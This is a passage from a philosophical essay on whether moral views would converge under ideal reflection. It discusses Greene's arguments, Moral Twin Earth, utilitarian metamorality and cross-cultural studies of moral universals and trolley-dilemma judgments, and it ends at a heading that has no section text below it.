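Smith, Jackson and Lewis all define moral terms by what "we" would think or want under better conditions. In *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality*, his Princeton doctoral dissertation, Greene (2002) argues that such definitions fail because there could be people who meet the conditions and still approve of cruelty. Lewis and Harman, two of the philosophers he argues against, supervised him.

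Greene also argues from psychology that the moral views of actual societies differ too much to contain a hidden consensus. But he says he is "somewhat optimistic" about moral convergence in the long run, and denies only that it would amount to discovering a moral truth.

### How much rationality asks of people

On a view close to Smith's, the wrong acts are exactly those we would disapprove of if we were fully informed and perfectly rational. When we call an act wrong, we usually mean that nobody should do it, whatever they want. So the definition must use a kind of rationality that nobody can reasonably disregard.

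A thin notion of rationality, which requires little more than consistency, comes closest to this, but it leaves selfish people as they are. A man with a full granary in a famine might care only about his own comfort, even though he knows how many of his neighbours will starve and can picture it vividly. He has no false beliefs or contradictions to correct, so more reflection of this kind would not lead him to share.

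A more demanding definition of rationality might require people to care about others. The man with the granary would then be irrational, and all rational people would agree that he should share. But they would agree only because we defined rationality to include concern for others, which was one of the values in dispute. The man can also ask why he should be rational in that sense.

Greene concludes that no notion of rationality is both thin enough and thick enough, but he has not shown this for every possible notion. Smith's later argument tries to derive a concern for others solely from what it is to be an agent. If it succeeded, it would provide such a notion.

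He also sets Smith a demanding test by asking whether the definition is true simply because of what "wrong" means. It probably isn't, because people have known what "wrong" meant without tying it to ideal reasoning. The rulers of ancient Israel were not talking about ideal reasoners when they said it was wrong for anyone but a priest to enter the inner sanctuary of the Temple, and many religious people have thought that one avoids sin through faith, not by thinking harder.

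A definition, like "water is H2O", can be true without being part of a word's meaning. Greene replies that chemists can explain why water is H2O, but at some point we could no longer explain why wrongness is the same thing as what ideal reasoners disapprove of, and would have to accept it as a bare fact. He finds that implausible, which is a reason to doubt the definition but does not refute it.

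### A planet that reflects and still approves of torture

Jackson relies on the morality that ordinary people would have after enough critical reflection. If reflection is enough only when it has led people to the correct morality, everyone who completes it will agree. But the definition is then empty, because wrong acts are defined only as the ones people would call wrong once they had got morality right. Greene makes a similar point about the fact that a virus causes AIDS. Fully informed people will believe this, but their belief doesn't make it true.

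Jackson avoids the problem by allowing that people who start in different places may end up in different places. Greene then imagines a planet, which he calls Moral Twin Earth, where this has happened. He first describes a penal colony whose inmates follow what they call their moral code when they kill and maim each other with little cause and torture each other as a pastime. He then drops the prison story and supposes that our own society would have developed this way if early human history had gone slightly differently. No amount of critical reflection would change these people's minds.

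The name comes from a thought experiment that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published in the early 1990s. They were arguing against a kind of realism on which moral words get their reference in much the same way as scientific words. As *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, such a realist might say that "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates our practice of praise and blame, such as maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, a different property regulates that practice. The realist then has to say that the two peoples' words refer to different things, so they are not really disagreeing when one calls an act right and the other calls it wrong. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue that this kind of realism turns into relativism.

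According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, realists usually reply either by explaining away the intuition that the two peoples disagree or by giving a different account of moral language. Jorn Sonderholm tried the first reply in 2013, arguing that such intuitions are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons answered him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

### Who are "we"?

Suppose, after ideal reflection, people on Earth would condemn torture and Twin Earthlings would approve of it. On all three definitions, whether torture is wrong then depends on who "we" are, and Greene thinks every choice of "we" fails.

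If "we" includes the Twin Earthlings, then we do not all disapprove of torture, and the definition no longer implies that it is wrong. If each society is its own "we", torture is wrong on Earth but not on Twin Earth. Most people would reject that too, because they would presumably say that torturing people for fun would still be wrong in a society that accepted it and went on accepting it however carefully its members thought.

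The remaining choice, which philosophers call rigidifying, is to let "we" mean us, wherever the act takes place. "Wrong" then refers to whatever our own morality would condemn after reflection, so torture is wrong on every planet. But the Twin Earthlings can tie their word to their own standards in the same way and correctly say that torture is "not wrong". Greene compares the two sides to a person in New York and a person in San Francisco arguing over the phone about which city is "here". Both are right, so they don't really disagree.

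Greene says that people who condemn torture usually assume an "ultimate asymmetry" between those who are morally right and those who are morally wrong. We can call our standards better than the Twin Earthlings', but only by our own standards, and they can say the same about theirs.

Lewis was aware of the problem, and on the strictest reading of his theory "we" means all of humanity. Greene replies that we would condemn the Twin Earthlings whether or not they counted as human. Firth's ideal observer theory doesn't use the word "we", but it raises a similar question about whether a Twin Earthling is "normal" enough to be an ideal observer.

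A relativist can accept the symmetry and say that moral truth is like legality. Smoking marijuana may be legal in Amsterdam and illegal in New York, and there is no further question of whether it is legal in itself. Greene answers that people don't mean their moral claims this way. When Human Rights Watch says that female genital mutilation is wrong, it is not just reporting that its own framework forbids the practice.

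Harman tries to meet this objection by comparing morality with motion, which turned out to be relative although people had assumed it was absolute. Greene replies that we can go on talking as if motion were absolute only because we nearly all share the same frame of reference. If people were constantly rushing past each other at close to the speed of light, it would make little sense to say that something was simply "moving", and even less to fight about it. He thinks morality is like that, because people have many different moral frameworks and do fight about right and wrong. He therefore considers relativism a form of moral scepticism.

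Both replies rely on Greene's view of what ordinary people mean, which he mostly assumes. He admits that proving their words are as definite as he thinks would take a great deal of historical and sociological research.

### Possible people and actual people

Moral Twin Earth shows that moral views could diverge even after ideal reflection, but not that the views of actual humans would. Greene stipulates that the Twin Earthlings would reflect fully without changing their minds, and he does not claim that any human society is like theirs.

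A fully rational people who approve of torture may not even be possible. We can describe them, but we can also describe a mathematician who finds the largest prime number, and no such number exists. Smith could say that the Twin Earthlings must have made a mistake, but he would have to identify it without assuming that good reasoning leads to the right morality. Otherwise his definition would become empty too.

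The possibility matters more for some theories than for others. Smith's 1994 formula covers every possible rational agent, so a single torturer who reasons perfectly would refute it. Jackson accepts that his claims might hold only relative to each group, so Twin Earth is unwelcome for him but doesn't refute his theory. Twin Earth is almost no help in judging whether the Semai and the Yanomamö would come to share norms, because that requires evidence about human beings.

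### One capacity, many moral senses

Greene's psychological argument does not depend on Moral Twin Earth being possible. He holds that humans share a single capacity for acquiring many different moral senses, rather than a single moral sense. On this view, the moral instinct, like the instinct for language, is "universal in form but local in content". Sripada and Stich reached much the same view, but Greene relies mainly on Haidt and Shweder.

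Like Benedict, Greene compares a culture's range of moral feelings to a language's range of sounds. He adds that adults who did not hear certain speech sounds in childhood can no longer tell them apart. In Orissa, India, a menstruating mother may tell her child not to touch her because she is polluted. The child learns to feel that some kinds of contact are dangerous, and later finds ideas about purity obvious. An American visitor can learn the rules about purity only as facts.

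Greene also cites a study by Yasuko Minoura (1992) of Japanese children whose fathers had moved to the United States for work. Children who spent a few years there between the ages of nine and fifteen tended to adopt American ways of treating friends and handling problems with other people. Those who left before the age of nine showed no lasting effect. Those who arrived after fifteen knew the American norms very well but felt awkward following them.

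The late arrivals are the most relevant group, because they had the information but their feelings had not yet adjusted to it. Ideal reflection might likewise fail to change people's reactions. But the study was about how to behave with friends, and feeling awkward about a custom is different from thinking it wrong. The youngest group also shows that some early learning fades.

The other part of the argument explains why people take their own moral sense to be correct. Telling a man's face from a woman's requires very complex processing, but we are not aware of it, and the face just looks male or female. Greene thinks most moral judgments are similar. A feeling arises quickly from processes we cannot observe, and we experience it as seeing that the act is wrong. Faces really are male or female, but he thinks nothing is really right or wrong, so he calls the moral case a projective error,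 in which people mistake their feelings for a property of the act.

He supports the claim about feeling with a brain-imaging experiment in which people considered moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. In another, someone can save the five by turning the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Most people accept turning the trolley but not pushing the man. Three brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" harms like the push, and those who approved of such harms took longer to answer.

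This is fairly good evidence that emotion influences such judgments, but not that they are false, since a feeling could be a response to something real. Greene knows this, and he bases his case against moral truth on the conceptual argument.

If two societies each think they can see that the other is wrong, we should expect their disagreement to be stubborn. Greene thinks it highly unlikely that different cultures come close to agreeing on how to organise society. He doubts that even Americans share one conception of justice, and points out that Robert Nozick rejected John Rawls's theory of justice although they taught in the same department. Both had thought about the subject for years, so their dispute is some evidence that reflection may not lead people to agree, though only from two people.

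However, fully informed people would understand moral psychology. If Greene is right, they would know that their feelings are not perceptions of moral facts, and they might hold their views less firmly. His psychological argument is therefore better evidence that ordinary people will keep disagreeing than that they would still disagree after ideal reflection.

### Herders with different moralities

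Greene developed these ideas for a wider audience in his book *Moral Tribes* (2013). In a talk about the book, published by the Carnegie Council, he begins with Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons". Herders share a pasture, and each gains by adding animals, because he keeps the profit while everyone shares the loss of grass. They all add animals until the pasture fails. Morality helps prevent this by getting people to put the group ahead of themselves.

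Greene adds a sequel to Hardin's story, in which several tribes live around a forest and each has solved the problem in its own way. One has divided its pasture into private plots, and another owns a single herd in common. The tribes also pray to different gods and have different rules about defending their honour. Then the forest burns down, new grass grows, and all the tribes move in. Their moralities conflict, even though the tribes are not selfish. Greene calls this the tragedy of common-sense morality.

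Greene illustrates this with an experiment by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues, who had people in different cities play an investment game similar to Fehr and Gächter's. In Boston and Copenhagen, players contributed a lot throughout. In Athens and Muscat, contributions started low and stayed low, and some players paid to punish those who had contributed. The rules were the same everywhere, so Greene attributes the differences to culture and experience. But these are differences in how people cooperate with strangers, and people who are wary of strangers may still value cooperation among those they know.

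In his dissertation, Greene had blamed much of the trouble on moral realism, which he compared to pollution. Someone who is sure they know the moral truth may get a better deal by refusing to compromise, but living among stubborn people makes everyone worse off. He proposed that adults mostly stop talking as if there were facts about right and wrong.

Later research gives this proposal mixed support. *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?* cites findings that moral absolutists are less tolerant of political disagreement, as Greene would expect. But it also cites a finding that people who read arguments for relativism were more likely to cheat than people who read arguments for absolutism. Greene is not a relativist, and he thinks people's concern for others does not depend on a belief in moral truth. Still, the cheating result suggests that undermining this belief could do harm.

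### Is happiness a common currency?

*Moral Tribes* proposes settling conflicts between tribes with a "metamorality", a shared standard for making trade-offs between the values of different groups. Greene's candidate is utilitarianism, the view that we should make people as happy as possible overall and count everyone's happiness equally. In the Carnegie Council talk, he argues that if we keep asking why we care about something, such as honesty, we eventually reach someone's happiness or suffering. He admits that this is "highly controversial".

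Part of this currency is close to universal. Greene says nearly everyone agrees that making someone happier is good, other things being equal, although some people would make an exception for criminals they think deserve to suffer. Opponents in the abortion debate can each admit that the other side's policy would have some good effects. But like most entries on Brown's list, this is a general theme that doesn't determine a specific rule. People can agree that happiness matters and still disagree about how much it matters compared with loyalty, purity or keeping a promise.

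Very few people think that only happiness matters. Greene himself says almost nobody is a full-blown utilitarian, and *Sidetracked by trolleys* notes that commonsense morality recognises many rules and considerations. The chain of questions can also end with something other than happiness. A priest in Orissa might accept that opening the inner sanctuary would please visitors and harm nobody, but still say that the sanctuary's purity matters in itself.

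Impartiality is even further from being a universal. Brown's list includes favouring one's own group, and Greene calls counting everyone equally "a very untribal thing to think". In one of his experiments, 68 per cent of people asked to imagine being in a country hit by a typhoon said they would be obliged to donate. Only about half as many said so when asked to imagine being at home while a friend in the affected country showed them everything by phone.

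People may also disagree about what to count. *At what line does poor horsemanship cross the line to abuse*, a study of online arguments about horse riding, considers Greene's proposal as a way to reduce the conflict. It notes that the groups have different ideas of what is good for a horse and may weigh the interests of animals and people differently.

Greene replies that a common currency does not have to be what anyone values most. He compares utilitarianism to a second language, which everyone can use but nobody speaks as comfortably as their own. *Regulating Genome Editing* describes his view as being that people should be able to understand the shared standard even if they disagree with it. He also says that there are at least facts about what makes people happy, whereas appeals to rights usually just express each side's gut reactions.

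This is a reasonable case for using happiness in negotiations, but people can understand happiness without accepting it in exchange for other things they value. The priest could understand exactly how much pleasure the visitors would get and still refuse to trade purity for it.

### Dismissing intuitions without moral truth

Although Greene criticizes defining morality by convergence, he predicts that people will increasingly accept the currency. He thinks those who know the facts about morality, including where their intuitions come from, are likely to converge on utilitarian values. He denies that this would make utilitarianism true, and says that his "speculations will have to suffice" for now because so few people know enough about both the psychology and the philosophy.

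The prediction assumes that people will give up intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism once they understand those intuitions. In the Carnegie Council talk, Greene reports that about 30 per cent of people approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, but about 60 per cent approve of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. He thinks the difference between a push and a switch does not matter morally, so the intuition against pushing should not decide which moral theory we accept.

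Kraaijeveld and Sauer (2018), in *Metamorality without Moral Truth*, consider three objections to Greene's case and find one serious. Greene has to deny any moral truth, because otherwise the tribes could look for it and would not need a metamorality. But if there is no moral truth, it is unclear what entitles him to reject intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. In the trapdoor case, for instance, there would be no fact about whether the difference between a push and a switch matters morally.

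The dissertation suggests a reply. Greene could say that he is looking for a practical guideline, not calling the intuition false, and that he expects people to care less about an intuition once they know its origin. This removes the inconsistency, but the case for utilitarianism then depends on whether people's values would change in this way.

His own example suggests they might not. He writes that he is still selfish even though he knows why, and that understanding why people favour themselves and their families does little in practice to weaken the tendency. He keeps impartiality as an ideal but does not expect to live up to it. If this knowledge does little to change someone who wants to be a utilitarian, it may do even less to change people who value family loyalty for its own sake.

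*Tragedy of the Commons, Metamorality, and Metaethics* makes the related objection that Greene denies objective moral truth but treats impartiality as an objective principle. He can answer that impartiality is only what a standard needs for all the tribes to accept it. But this gives tribes a reason to be impartial only if they want a settlement, and a tribe strong enough to take the whole pasture might not want one.

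Philosophers also disagree about whether the brain research helps Greene's case. Selim Berker argued that on the most promising reading of Greene's argument, the neuroscience plays no part in supporting the conclusion. Greene defended its relevance in a 2014 article and has revised the argument several times, but Königs (2018) still sides with Berker. If they are right, Greene's case for discounting an intuition depends on a judgment about which features of an act matter morally, and people from different tribes may not share that judgment.

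## How much moral agreement cross-cultural studies find

Brown listed moral themes without measuring how often they occur, and Greene relied mainly on examples and psychology when he concluded that cultures come nowhere near a consensus. Other researchers have since tried to count how often moral views recur across cultures, and their results seem to conflict. One team found that people approve of cooperation practically everywhere, while another found societies that sometimes disregard whether a wrongdoer meant harm. Much of the contrast comes from how detailed each team's questions were. People agree more on whether something is good at all than on how much it counts when it conflicts with something else.

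### Is cooperation good everywhere?

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) run a coarse test of their theory against the records of 60 societies. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which arise when people could all gain by working together or by fighting less. Using game theory, they identify seven solutions: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. Their theory predicts that people in every society will regard all seven as good.

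The 60 societies form a stratified random sample from a large archive of ethnographies. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Two authors read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The coders agreed only moderately at first. They agreed poorly on fairness because the third coder had included every kind of sharing. They settled their differences by discussion.

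The behaviour counted as good in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a display of dominance, but seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk also valued respect for property.

This is better evidence than Brown had. Curry and colleagues note that his book gives no data for its moral universals, so they treat them as hypotheses. But even if no society condemns a behaviour, some may not praise it. The coders found praise for respecting property in 90 per cent of societies, for helping kin in 78, for helping the group in 73, for reciprocity in 72, for deference in 58, for bravery in 53 and for fairness in only 15. Some societies probably held values that the archive did not record. The coders found only one of the seven values for the Somali and only one for the Khasi, and it is hard to believe that either people has no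 others. The coders also tended to find more values in a society when the archive held more paragraphs on it.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words associated with each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and used a computer to count those words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They estimated that fairness was present in 47 per cent of societies, the lowest share for any of the seven values, and helping the group in 90 per cent, the highest. Regions differed only slightly.

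Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are too high. In the original 60 societies, the program marked 579 paragraphs as being about family values, of which human coders had marked only 110. It predicted fairness in 58 per cent of those societies, compared with the 15 per cent in which human coders found it. Alfano and colleagues reply that moral words were about as common in the new societies as in the original ones, so the true figures are probably similar. This is reasonable, but it makes the larger study a check on the smaller one rather than independent evidence of near-universal values.

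Their spot checks also found cases that fit less well. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and that their heroes are healers. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other, and regarded successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between the seven values, with courage outweighing property. That may be right about theft, but the !Kung simply seem not to admire bravery in fighting.

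### What the coding could miss

The categories in the first study were very broad. Reciprocity included both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologised. A society that expects an injured man to kill and one that expects him to forgive would therefore both count as valuing reciprocity. Respect for property meant not stealing "from your group at least", so the study did not show whether people thought it was acceptable to rob outsiders.

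Societies agree less on narrower moral questions. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge. In another survey, 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by a victim's kin as legitimate, and only 38 regarded it as a duty. People can agree that injuries call for a response and still disagree about whether a victim's family may kill in return.

The coders also counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made a positive result more likely. Curry and colleagues reply that they would have noticed open indifference to any of the seven behaviours but found none. But ethnographers are more likely to write down what people praise or condemn than what they don't care about.

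Another objection is that the coders looked only for cooperation. In comments published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people also moralise sex, the treatment of the dead, and hitting. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* raises a similar doubt about whether current theories cover all the moral concerns of non-Western societies, and tries to derive categories from the texts themselves. Curry and colleagues answer that many of these concerns may turn out to be about cooperation. For example, rules about corpses may protect public health, and rules against adultery may protect an agreement between spouses.

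They give a similar answer about India's ban on killing cows, which Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban had offered as a moral rule that does not promote cooperation. They say Hindus may think of the cow as family, and quote the saying "the cow is our mother". This is close to Rachels's imaginary society, where any cow might be somebody's grandmother. But a theory that can explain the ban this way could explain almost any taboo. The objection does not refute the main finding, since people could value all seven behaviours and other things too. It does limit what the finding implies about morality as a whole, because two societies could share all seven values and still disagree about sex or purity.

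Bloom also asks whether utilitarians who deny special duties to kin, or anarchists who reject deference, are evidence against the theory. Curry and colleagues call them outliers and point out that the sample included no such society. That is a fair reply if the question is what societies value now. But utilitarians usually reach their view by thinking about morality, so a survey of customs can't show whether other people would come to agree with them after more reflection.

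Dependence between societies is a smaller problem here than it was for Brown, because the archive's designers chose the 60 societies partly to reduce it. Curry and colleagues admit that the sample does not eliminate it, but add that statistical methods can now correct for shared ancestry and contact, which would let researchers use many more societies.

Translation is harder to correct for, because the coders read English descriptions by outsiders. In the archive, one ethnographer writes that the Navajo believe they must repay every debt, while another writes that they regard help as free and have no idea of a moral obligation to return it. The accounts may describe different situations, or at least one ethnographer may have misunderstood, and a coder can't tell which.

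### The same order, at different levels

In studies of trolley cases, people judge a particular act, which allows a finer comparison. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. They used Greene's two cases, which they call Switch and Footbridge, and a third called Loop. In Loop, someone can divert the trolley onto a side track where it will hit one person, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. Nobody has to push anyone, but the five survive only because the trolley hits the one.

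In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch, less willing in Loop, and least willing in Footbridge. The country averages were 81, 72 and 51 per cent. The levels varied considerably between countries, and the gap between Loop and Footbridge also varied. Since the Footbridge average was so close to half, most people presumably approved of pushing the man in some countries and opposed it in others.

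Awad and colleagues found that acceptance of sacrifice was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations for the three cases were between 0.56 and 0.67, and they remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism. One possible explanation is that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friendships are hard to replace. If people are only hiding unpopular opinions, some of the difference between countries is not moral disagreement. But Awad and colleagues also suggest that the social pressure against endorsing sacrifice may make certain ideas unthinkable, in which case people's actual views would differ.

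The respondents were visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to collect opinions on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The self-driving car results, published in 2018, showed a similar pattern. Visitors broadly preferred saving more people and saving the young, though these preferences were stronger in some countries than in others. Visitors chose to take part, and about a third of those who answered the trolley questions were young, college-educated men. Such men in Brazil and South Korea may resemble each other more than they resemble their own grandparents, so the sample may overstate agreement between countries. It also leaves out people who don't use the internet.

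In a separate study by many laboratories, *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Hartanto and Tiong (2022) found that people in every group of countries objected more to a sacrifice that required physical force. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, the same study found that people in all 45 countries accepted the sacrifice more in Switch than in Footbridge. The researchers had also expected force to matter more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others, but the evidence for this was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern groups. They found no strong link between collectivism and people's judgments, so a simple contrast between an individualist West and a collectivist East does not explain the variation.

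A more recent study, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, summarises the evidence in the same way: people everywhere seem to rank the cases in the same order, but they differ in how acceptable they find them. But it objects that Awad and colleagues had no direct evidence that the order comes from basic mental processes rather than cultural norms. The order could also be shared because people everywhere have learned similar norms about using force.

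There is much less research outside industrial societies, and its results are mixed. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that Indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley of Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good, but *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifices for the greater good among horticulturalists in Nicaragua. Small-scale societies evidently differ among themselves too, so one of them can't represent the rest.

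### Intentions, distance and fair shares

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, used the same method in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones to test whether everyone judges a deliberate harm more severely than an accident, as many philosophers and psychologists have assumed. The small-scale societies included hunter-gatherers, herders and horticulturalists. People in all ten societies took intentions and circumstances into account, but those in the two Western societies gave them more weight (Medical Xpress, 2016). In some cases, intentions made no difference.

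These results suggest that everyone can care about intentions, but how much they care depends on the society and the act. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the weight people give to intentions in large industrialised societies may come from fairly recent cultural norms rather than human nature. If so, a Western philosopher who expects people to excuse accidents after ideal reflection may be generalising from a local norm.

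However, people who seem to give intentions little weight may still understand why they matter. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) examines reactions to incest in Madagascar. People there expect catastrophe even when a couple did not know they were related. The punishment falls on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people understand the role of intention very well when they discuss other wrongs, and even when they discuss incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that people who think about incest consider both who is to blame and what such an act would mean for society. A researcher who asks only how bad the act was may therefore mistake a judgment about what it means for society for a judgment about blame.

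*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people in all societies, not only small-scale ones, ignore intentions in some contexts and judge only by actions and outcomes. Societies may differ mainly in how many contexts they do this in.

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues studied whether a wrong seems less bad when it is far away. They questioned 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. Participants heard seven short stories in their own language, including ones about a theft from a stranger, a man beating his wife without provocation, and a rape. After checking that everyone had understood each story, the researchers asked how bad the act was, and how bad it would be if an authority figure had said it was not bad, if it had happened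 long ago, or if it had happened in a distant society.

People rated the acts as bad or extremely bad about 95 per cent of the time, though the researchers had chosen acts that involved clear harm or injustice. In all seven societies, people judged the same acts less harshly if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had this effect in four societies, and the other three showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. These results are hard to reconcile with Turiel's view that people regard moral rules as independent of place and authority. The procedure may explain part of the shift in ratings, because participants always rated the original act first and may have felt they should change their answer when the question changed.

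Fessler and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They reason that condemning a neighbour can protect a person's reputation and deter future wrongs, while condemning a stranger in another country achieves little. People share this tendency, but it leads them to judge the same act differently, and they would have to give it up to agree about such acts. A Fijian villager would judge a theft in her village more harshly than a Californian who heard about it, and the reverse would be true of a theft in California.

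Societies also differed in how much distance and authority affected their judgments. For cheating a stranger in the market, the effect was relatively small among the Shuar of South America and the Ukrainian villagers. In California, on the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Tsimane, this was one of the wrongs for which the effect was largest.

Findings about fairness also depend on how researchers put the question. Henrich and his colleagues had people in small-scale societies play bargaining games, such as one in which a player proposes how to split some money and a second player can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Curry and colleagues cite this research as evidence that equal shares are a common rule across cultures. Awad and colleagues say that few people in such games are purely selfish but that cultures differ over what counts as a fair division. Both can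 be right, because people can agree that a player should share some of the money without agreeing that the share should be half.

People who value fairness can still disagree about what is fair. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) presents a moral foundations questionnaire that covers six foundations and separates equality, the same for everyone, from proportionality, more for those who contribute more. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In an experiment by Peter DeScioli and colleagues, one player did three times as much work as another, and each thought the division that paid them more was fairer. The one who had worked more favoured dividing the earnings by effort, and the other favoured dividing them equally.

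Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, still describes how moral judgment varies across cultures as poorly understood, and leaves open whether any moral universals exist, even though 961 of 962 observations were favourable. Barrett, who led the study of intentions, also points out that most theories of morality in cognitive science come from European traditions and rarely from the communities that researchers study. Researchers may therefore have measured agreement on the questions they considered important and missed values that matter more elsewhere.

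### Hiring a cousin

A simple model shows how two societies can share their values and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose that people in both societies think it good to help kin and bad to treat job applicants unfairly. A manager is deciding whether to hire her cousin over a better-qualified stranger. Let K be the good that hiring the cousin would do for the family and F the unfairness to the stranger, each on a scale from 0 to 10. People approve of hiring the cousin if

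(weight of kin × K) − (weight of fairness × F)

is greater than zero. In the first society, kin has a weight of 0.7 and fairness 0.3. In the second, the weights are reversed.

| Case | K | F | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cousin is almost as good as the stranger | 6 | 1 | 4.2 − 0.3 = 3.9, approve | 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1, approve |
| The cousin is clearly worse | 6 | 5 | 4.2 − 1.5 = 2.7, approve | 1.8 − 3.5 = −1.7, disapprove |
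| The cousin can't do the job and hardly needs it | 2 | 9 | 1.4 − 2.7 = −1.3, disapprove | 0.6 − 6.3 = −5.7, disapprove |

Suppose two societies both value kin and fairness, but the first gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the second reverses those weights. A coder who recorded only whether each society held the two values would find complete agreement. The first society approves of favoring family as long as the unfairness is less than about 2.3 times the benefit to the family (0.7 ÷ 0.3), and the second approves only if it is less than about 0.43 times the benefit (0.3 ÷ 0.7). They disagree about every case between those limits and agree about the easier cases outside them.

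Both societies also rank the three cases in the same order, and they would do so with any positive weights, because each case in the table is more unfair than the one before without helping the family more. The trolley cases are similar. In all three, one person dies and five live. In Loop, unlike Switch, the death helps to save the five, and Footbridge adds physical force. Any society that objects to these features at all will tend to rank the cases in the same order. The universal order is therefore good evidence that people object to the same things, but not that they object equally strongly.

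Real people don't add up numbers like this, and some would refuse to weigh a duty to kin against anything else. But Curry and colleagues found 18 ethnographic passages that described a conflict between two of their seven values, and in half of these the conflict was between helping family and helping the group. They had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group, but they couldn't measure this because the records showed only whether people held a value, not how strongly.

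Such disagreements also occur within a single tradition. In his comments on the study, Wong mentions that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with his father's wishes.

Curry and colleagues offer a hopeful explanation of why societies weigh the same values differently. They predict that people give more weight to the kinds of cooperation they depend on most, so those who live mainly among relatives will put family first, and those who deal with many strangers will care more about impartial fairness. If that is right, the two societies may be following one conditional universal, a shared norm that requires different things in different circumstances. Perhaps people in the first society can rely only on relatives when they are ill or out of work. The second society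 might then agree that the manager should hire her cousin there, and the first might agree that she should not in a country with public insurance. But if each kept its verdict after learning how the other lived, they would disagree about the weights themselves.

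## Whether moral disagreements survive agreement on the facts

Two societies that judge the same act in opposite ways may still share their basic values. Anyone who claims that they don't has to rule out the defusing explanations, which attribute the disagreement to something other than a difference in basic values. Four of these explanations are common, and each needs its own evidence because it is easy to suggest one after the fact.

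| Defusing explanation | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Different circumstances | The custom fades when conditions change, and each side accepts the other's custom for the other's conditions |
| Different factual or religious beliefs | People who hold the same belief give the same verdict wherever they live, and those who lose the belief change their verdict |
| Self-interest | People's views follow what benefits them, and people with nothing at stake agree |
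| Poor reasoning | One side makes errors that show up outside the dispute, and correcting them changes its verdict |

Realists often appeal to self-interest to explain moral disagreement. Peter Singer argues that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, argues that even if Singer is right, it is not surprising that hardly anyone agrees with him, because people who agreed would have to give up either their money or their good opinion of themselves. Self-interest also helps to explain why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where they usually have less at stake.

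The charge of poor reasoning is easy to abuse, since each side could call the other irrational just for disagreeing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Psychology*, John Doris and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of a cognitive defect that is independent of the disputed values and helps explain why people hold them.

### Hopi children and their birds

Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that no factual difference could explain, and thought he had found one among the Hopi of the American Southwest. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them on a string as pets. The children played with them roughly, and the birds seldom lived long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected.

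In the 1954 study, Brandt checked whether the Hopi believed something about animals that would make the play harmless. His informants did not believe that animals felt no pain, or that animals were rewarded in the afterlife for suffering. If anything, the Hopi considered animals closer to human beings than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a basic difference in attitude, though he warned that ethnography is too uncertain for much confidence on this point.

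Brandt's questions make the most obvious factual explanations unlikely, but they do not rule out a difference in imagination. Someone can know that a bird feels pain without picturing what the string is like for it, and Brandt's account of ideal reflection requires both. Adults can also fail to object to what children do without thinking it right.

Moody-Adams criticises the inference itself. She argues that what people say and do has a meaning specific to their culture, so an outsider cannot be certain that the two sides are judging the same thing. A Hopi adult and a white visitor might both see a child with a bird on a string and understand the scene quite differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that careful observation and interviews can reduce this uncertainty, and that if they could not, realists could not use fieldwork to show underlying agreement between societies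 either. This is a fair answer to the general objection, but a critic can still ask for more detail about any particular case, and Brandt's evidence on the birds is fairly thin.

### A widow who eats fish

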